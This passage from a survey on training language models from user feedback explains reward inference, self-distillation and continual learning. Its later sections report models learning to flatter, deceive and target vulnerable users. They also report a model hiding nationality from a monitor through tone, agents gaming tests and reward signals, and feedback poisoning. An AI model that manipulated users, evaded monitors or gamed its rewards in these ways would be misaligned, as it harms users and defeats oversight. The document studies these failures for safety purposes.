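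Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, point out that a request can reveal a user's preferences through both the option chosen and the words used to describe it. Suppose a user looks at three flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". If the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, the choice alone suggests the user may like expensive flights. But the user mentioned the airline and not the price, which suggests the airline matters more.

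Their user model is a mixture:

P(message) = α × P(message as a way to pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(message as a description of the user's preferences)

Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5, between using the message only to identify a flight (α = 1) and using it only as a description (α = 0). Earlier work that translated words into actions and then applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to α = 1.

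The dataset contains 2,568 messages from 813 games. In each game, one player received hidden preferences over eight features, such as price and number of stops, and helped a partner book the right flights. After reading the messages, the model picked the best of three flights in 1,000 new sets. It was right 52.8% of the time using only the actions, 57.8% using only the descriptions and 59.1% using both. Guessing would give about 33%, and knowing three of the eight preferences exactly would give 60.2%.

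Descriptions were most useful early on, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first. Later, people often repeated those preferences, while each new choice of flight still revealed something about their other preferences. So the combined model's advantage over descriptions alone tended to grow with the number of messages.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Lin and colleagues tested it on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. In both studies, the researchers also assigned the preferences, so they knew the right answer, and the method only had to estimate eight or nine numbers. People who ask a chatbot for help have their own preferences, which nobody can write down as a short list of features.

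### Learning from the next message without a reward

Language models can often correct a reply once they have read the user's response to it. Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), relies on this ability and avoids both the list of features and the explicit reward.

After the user writes a message o, the same model sees the original history again, together with o and an instruction to let this future message guide its answer. Its probabilities under these conditions, π(y | x, o), are the hindsight policy. The method doesn't generate a new reply. It goes through the original reply token by token and calculates

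Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after YES from 0.5 to 0.05, the comma's A is −2.3, and the model learns to stop sooner. If the next message is unrelated to the reply, such as "What is 27*4?", A is close to zero for every token and the model hardly changes.

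#### Does it maximise a hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect this to inverse reinforcement learning with a proposition that rests on two main assumptions. The first is that users tend to write messages with a high reward:

P(o | x, y) proportional to p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o))

Here p(o | x) is the probability of the message before taking the reply into account. The second is that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule:

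π(y | x, o) proportional to π(y | x) × P(o | x, y)

If r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over the messages the user might write, then

average of log(π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)) = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The left side is A for the whole reply, averaged over the user's possible messages. The method therefore seems to maximise the user's hidden reward, apart from the normalising term Z.

The paper calls the assumptions idealised, and they weaken the conclusion considerably. Z depends on the reply, unlike the constant f(x) in comparisons, so it can change which reply ranks higher. If a user values one reply ten points more than another but would write the same things after both, Z cancels the whole difference.

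The second assumption also gives the wrong answer for complaints. Suppose a policy writes long and short replies equally often, and "Shorter, please" follows 40% of the long ones and 5% of the short ones. Given that message, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the reply was long at 89%, because long replies usually provoke it. But a language model that reads the complaint before replying writes something short, which is why the method can work. In the paper's example, a request for a more formal email lowers the probability of words like "Hey".

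So the proposition can't explain how the model learns from criticism. In a sound Bayesian account, the model would infer the user's taste from the message, as in the baker example, and then infer a better reply from that taste.

#### Results from real conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 20,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained signs of feedback. They dropped around 6,000 that had no follow-up after the first exchange. The other 14,000 gave about 50,000 examples, each containing the conversation history, a reply and the user's next message. The table shows scores before and after training. Arena-Hard refers to the second version of the benchmark.

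| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

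Most of the gains are small, and the largest came with a loss on difficult prompts. When trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B improved less on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, and fell slightly on difficult prompts, to 13.4. Still, any gain is notable because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies in the data, and users were often unhappy with them. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those replies, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. These benchmarks don't measure how well a model manages a conversation, even though the training data came from conversations.

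The method adapted much faster to individual users in simulation. A model that learned from a user who liked concise, casual replies beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 messages. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 messages, the model soon reversed its behaviour. However, the same language model played the user and judged the results. The simulated user also had instructions to comment briefly on how well each reply fitted its taste, and few real people give feedback so reliably.

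#### Only one message ahead

Each update uses only the message that comes right after the reply. The history includes earlier messages, so when the baker writes "Expand point 2", the model still has "Shorter, please" as context. But nothing later in the conversation can change the credit for an earlier reply.

This is a particular problem for clarifying questions. Suppose the assistant asks whether the dough had risen, and the baker says no. The hindsight policy is given that answer before it writes, so the question is unnecessary. It will probably give the question a low probability, and training will then discourage the question even though it produced the information the assistant needed. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't test this case.

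The method also learns nothing when a user leaves without responding. This affects the final reply of every longer conversation, as well as the 6,000 users who left after one reply, who may have been satisfied or may have given up. A Bayesian method could treat leaving as another possible user action. If users who want brevity are twice as likely to leave after a short reply as users who want detail, the baker's departure would raise the probability that the baker wants brevity from 0.67 to 0.80.

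### What a full method still needs

The hardest part is building a credible model of how users write. The likelihoods in the baker example were invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. Suppose users who want detail write "Shorter, please" 20% of the time, perhaps because many are reading on a phone. After both messages, the probability that the user wants brevity would be 0.33 instead of 0.67, and the long reply would be the better choice. Sumers and Lin could check such estimates against the true reward in their games, but a developer can't do that with real users.

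Language models could provide the likelihoods, but Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a model told to play a user is a poor guide to real users. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) addresses this problem by generating a representation of a user from a conversation, testing it by simulating a conversation of several exchanges, and revising it based on the result. It then trains a model to produce the improved representation directly. Even a good user model would need updating as the policy changes, because people write differently to a better assistant, as the teachers in the robot game did.

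Inference over many exchanges is also difficult because people repeat themselves, and the simple update treats each message as independent evidence. If the baker writes "Shorter, please" three times because the assistant keeps ignoring it, multiplying the likelihoods gives odds of 512 to 1 in favour of brevity. If the repetitions add no new information, the odds should stay at 8 to 1.

There are also far too many possible rewards to check one by one, so *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) fits an approximate distribution over the user's hidden state at each exchange. *Where and What* (2026) narrows the possibilities in a shopping conversation to the items the user might want, and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone who wanted each item would be to say what the user said. This resembles the method in the baker example, but it identifies an item rather than a general reward.

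Users' preferences also change over time. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies how language models update their beliefs over five rounds of flight choices with fixed preferences. Fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption for five rounds but not for a year of conversations. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates users whose preferences change after events in their lives. A model is given only the past conversations and must choose among five replies. If it relies on an old preference, it will rank them by a reward the user no longer has.

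A Bayesian method can allow for this by assuming a small chance of change between messages. With a 10% chance that the baker's taste switches, the probability of brevity falls from 0.89 to 0.81 before the second message and to 0.52 after it. At 0.52, the long reply is slightly better. The developer has to choose that 10%, and a bad choice makes the assistant either discard old preferences too quickly or keep them too long.

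Finally, the updates have to be practical to run, because retraining a large model after every message, separately for every user, would take a great deal of computation. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) leaves the chat model unchanged and updates two small vectors for each user, one for lasting preferences and one that resets after each session. The vectors influence which stored notes about the user the chat model sees. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) does retrain the model, but on a separate server, so that users don't have to wait. It uses the user's response to judge the model's last action and, where possible, to work out how the action should have been different.

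No published system seems to combine all these parts. The closest is probably *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), which maintains a set of hypotheses about the user and refines them as the conversation continues. The model is given the current hypotheses when it replies. In training, a second copy is also given the next user message, and the first copy learns to match the second's probabilities, much as in SDPO. The hypotheses can therefore carry evidence forward explicitly from earlier messages. But the model learns to imitate a better-informed copy of itself rather than maximise an inferred reward, and that copy has no access to anything after the next message. If the baker's answer about the dough leads to a good loaf several exchanges later, the question that prompted the answer gets no credit.

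## What new risks come with longer horizons and continual learning from users?

Training on whole conversations gives a policy credit for everything its replies lead to, including changes in the user. The user's rating at the end of a conversation depends partly on their mood, beliefs and standards, so a policy can raise the rating by changing these as well as by giving better help.

Suppose the baker shows the assistant the flat loaf. The baker would rate a plain diagnosis 0.7. If the assistant instead says that dense bread is the mark of a true artisan, the baker rates that reply 0.5, because it doesn't answer the question. But the flattered baker then rates every later reply 0.8 instead of 0.7. The final rating is the average over all replies.

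| Exchanges in the conversation | Final rating after a diagnosis | Final rating after flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

A judge that scores only the first reply would choose the diagnosis, but training on final ratings favours flattery once conversations run past three exchanges. The later replies are the same in both cases, so the extra points come entirely from the change in the baker.

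### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn this sort of behaviour from user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to conversations with the latest version, and the team trained the model on those labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which needs only good and bad examples rather than paired comparisons. The conversations had 128,000 different openings across four settings.

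| Setting | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking through a personal problem | 1 | To encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted encouragement |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | 2 | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user went ahead |
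| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, all the simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for the conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, but behaved properly with everyone else.

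A model that harms only vulnerable users is hard to catch. If they make up 2% of users, a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often changed little after training, even when every user had rewarded the harmful behaviour. In the 2% case, the trained model scored the same as the original.

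Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in conversations about personal problems. The team also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

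These results are stronger evidence about user ratings than about long horizons, since no conversation had more than two replies. Exploratory runs with up to ten steps did not produce noticeably more harm because training was too unstable. The prediction that longer horizons will make manipulation worse therefore still rests mainly on theory. The users were also simulated, though the argument holds even if only a small minority of real people rate replies in this way.

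The team found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication on newer models. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies a related problem, the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a better kind of test, in which people in the US, the UK and India discuss public policy, finance and health with a model. It measures how often the model uses manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change. However, to catch a model that targets 2% of users, the test would need to include a good number of those users.

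### Which version of the user should count?

Suppose the assistant in the baker example opens with a short lesson on how dough rises instead of flattery. The baker finds the lesson tedious and rates it 0.5, but then understands the later advice better and rates each of those replies 0.8. These ratings are the same as in the flattery case, so they can't be used to tell teaching from flattery.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the aim of alignment ambiguous. It extends the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change, partly in response to what the AI does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates the idea and scores it −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one +100. A policy that maximises total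 reward will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. The original Bob would object and the later Bob would approve, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right.

They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The table shows five of the eight.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
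| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to views they might outgrow |
| The person's as it would have developed without the AI | The system can't help people to improve their own judgement |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

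A system that uses the person's initial judgement can still change their mind indirectly, although this choice looks safest because it gives the system no direct reason to do so. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

Fresh feedback helps when a reward model goes out of date, but it doesn't solve this problem either. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and a newly trained reward model will treat them as what he wants.

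A short horizon removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Developers therefore can't make a system safe just by choosing the length of its horizon. They also have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable in its setting.

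### Looking ahead without optimising ahead

A developer may be able to keep some of the benefits of a long horizon without letting the policy optimise over one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise

immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

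immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what happens next. An overseer can see why asking about the dough should help and credit the question in advance. Flattering the baker gets 0.5 and the diagnosis gets 0.7. Higher ratings in later exchanges never count towards the flattery, so it would win only if the overseer approved of it.

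The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both the same rewards at each step. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA gave a lower measured reward but better code.

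In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more critically than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the model's decisions, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

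In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid world could block a camera to collect a reward twice. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to block the camera. But when the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. A developer could therefore compromise by optimising over a few steps and relying on approval for the rest.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on real or simulated outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. This is a problem for methods such as REFUEL and CollabLLM, which value a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation.

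MONA also conflicts with Liang and colleagues' remedy for misleading shopping assistants, which was to show raters how the purchase turned out. Farquhar and colleagues think rating with foresight will be safer for systems that people can't fully understand, with other methods to catch lies in single replies. Showing the outcome still seems sensible for a shopping assistant, because it is much harder to fake whether a television has 8K resolution than to influence a user's satisfaction.

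Knox and colleagues suggest that raters consider where a reply will lead. If so, ordinary reply-level training already resembles MONA. Each reply is rewarded separately, so the policy has no reason to plan a sequence of replies that earns reward only later. A developer who moves to conversation-level rewards gives up that protection so that the policy can learn strategies raters wouldn't have foreseen.

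Some of those strategies would be good. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still copy the expected answers from the tests into its code, and a chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply. Two of the four settings in Williams and colleagues' study fall into this category. The policy even has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current reply. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring, but they expected that much more capable systems might need MONA.

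### How ChatGPT became sycophantic

User ratings can cause trouble even without a long horizon, as happened with ChatGPT's GPT-4o update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

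OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

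Testing each change separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose the old rewards scored a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. The candid reply stays ahead after any one or two changes, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

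OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. Those results couldn't reveal the problem because they relied on much the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win.

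Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when user metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if people eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But if flattery makes people easier to please, as in the baker example, optimizing for long-term satisfaction would reward it more.

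### Which companies train on users now?

The clearest public account of continual training in 2026 is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. It describes how Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards for Composer, its coding agent. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, the team runs evaluations to check that the model hasn't got significantly worse.

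Cursor had already done this with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

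Other public accounts give less detail. Aigazine, an online AI publication, reported in early 2026 that Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 was learning from user feedback in weekly cycles. Meta's social chatbots, discussed earlier, received new preference data about once a month.

| System | What users provide | Time between updates | Checks before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Not stated |
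| Cursor Composer, March 2026 | Reactions to the agent's work | As little as 5 hours | Automated evaluations |
| Grok 4.20, early 2026 (reported) | Feedback on replies | 1 week | A/B tests |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, to April 2025 | Thumbs up and thumbs down | Months | Automated evaluations, safety tests, expert testing, A/B tests |

Other developers may train on user interactions without publishing how. SpaceXAI has acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so Cursor's practice may also have changed.

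In A/B tests, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also found ways to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

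Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its reward came from real users and gave questions too much credit, whereas reply-level labels may give them too little. The share of replies with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people who are trying to get work done will notice and complain. That is plausible for code, since users can tell whether it runs. It is less plausible for a chatbot that gives advice, since the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study rewarded the behaviour that harmed them. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for the kind of expert testing that found a hint of a problem with GPT-4o.

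### Poisoned feedback, silent users and privacy

Some users will try to manipulate the training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users who can only rate replies can use a small amount of malicious feedback to make a model spread false information to everyone.

A developer can filter the feedback before training on it. Jin and colleagues' reward-model filter is partly meant to keep out harmful follow-ups, but it won't catch a false claim if the reward model doesn't detect the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation method uses no reward model, so a developer would have to add a filter.

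Limiting each account's influence is another option. If 1,000 honest users submit one rating each and an attacker's ten accounts submit 200 each, the attacker supplies two-thirds of the ratings. With a limit of one rating per account, the attacker supplies about 1%. How well the limit works depends on how well the developer can stop people from opening more accounts.

Honest feedback can also mislead, because most users give none and those who do may not be representative. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 are not, but only 10% of the satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 40% of the dissatisfied. The developer sees 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down and concludes that half the users are unhappy. Counting each thumbs up 10 times and each thumbs down 2.5 times would correct for the different response rates, but to learn those rates, the developer would have to survey a random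 sample of users, including people who normally leave no rating.

Averages also hide differences between users. In Jin and colleagues' sample of 5,000 people from WildChat, about 50% preferred expansive replies and 36% preferred concise ones. A single policy trained on the average would tend to serve the larger group. Their persona-based rewards address this, even for requests that received no feedback, but they trained only on users with enough history and meaningful feedback. The results therefore don't show how well the method would serve people who rarely give feedback.

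Personas make privacy harder to protect because they collect what someone has revealed over many conversations. OpenAI said in its account of the sycophancy case that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A model trained on such conversations might later repeat details to another user. Developers can limit training to conversations from users who consent, but those users may not be typical.

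They can also keep personal information out of the shared model. Deletion is fairly simple with the method described earlier, which stores each user's preferences in two small vectors, but removing one person's influence from a model's weights is difficult. If the weights do have to be trained on user data, differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can change them and adds random noise to obscure whatever influence remains. The same limit would weaken a poisoning attack from a single account, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn what a small group of users needs.
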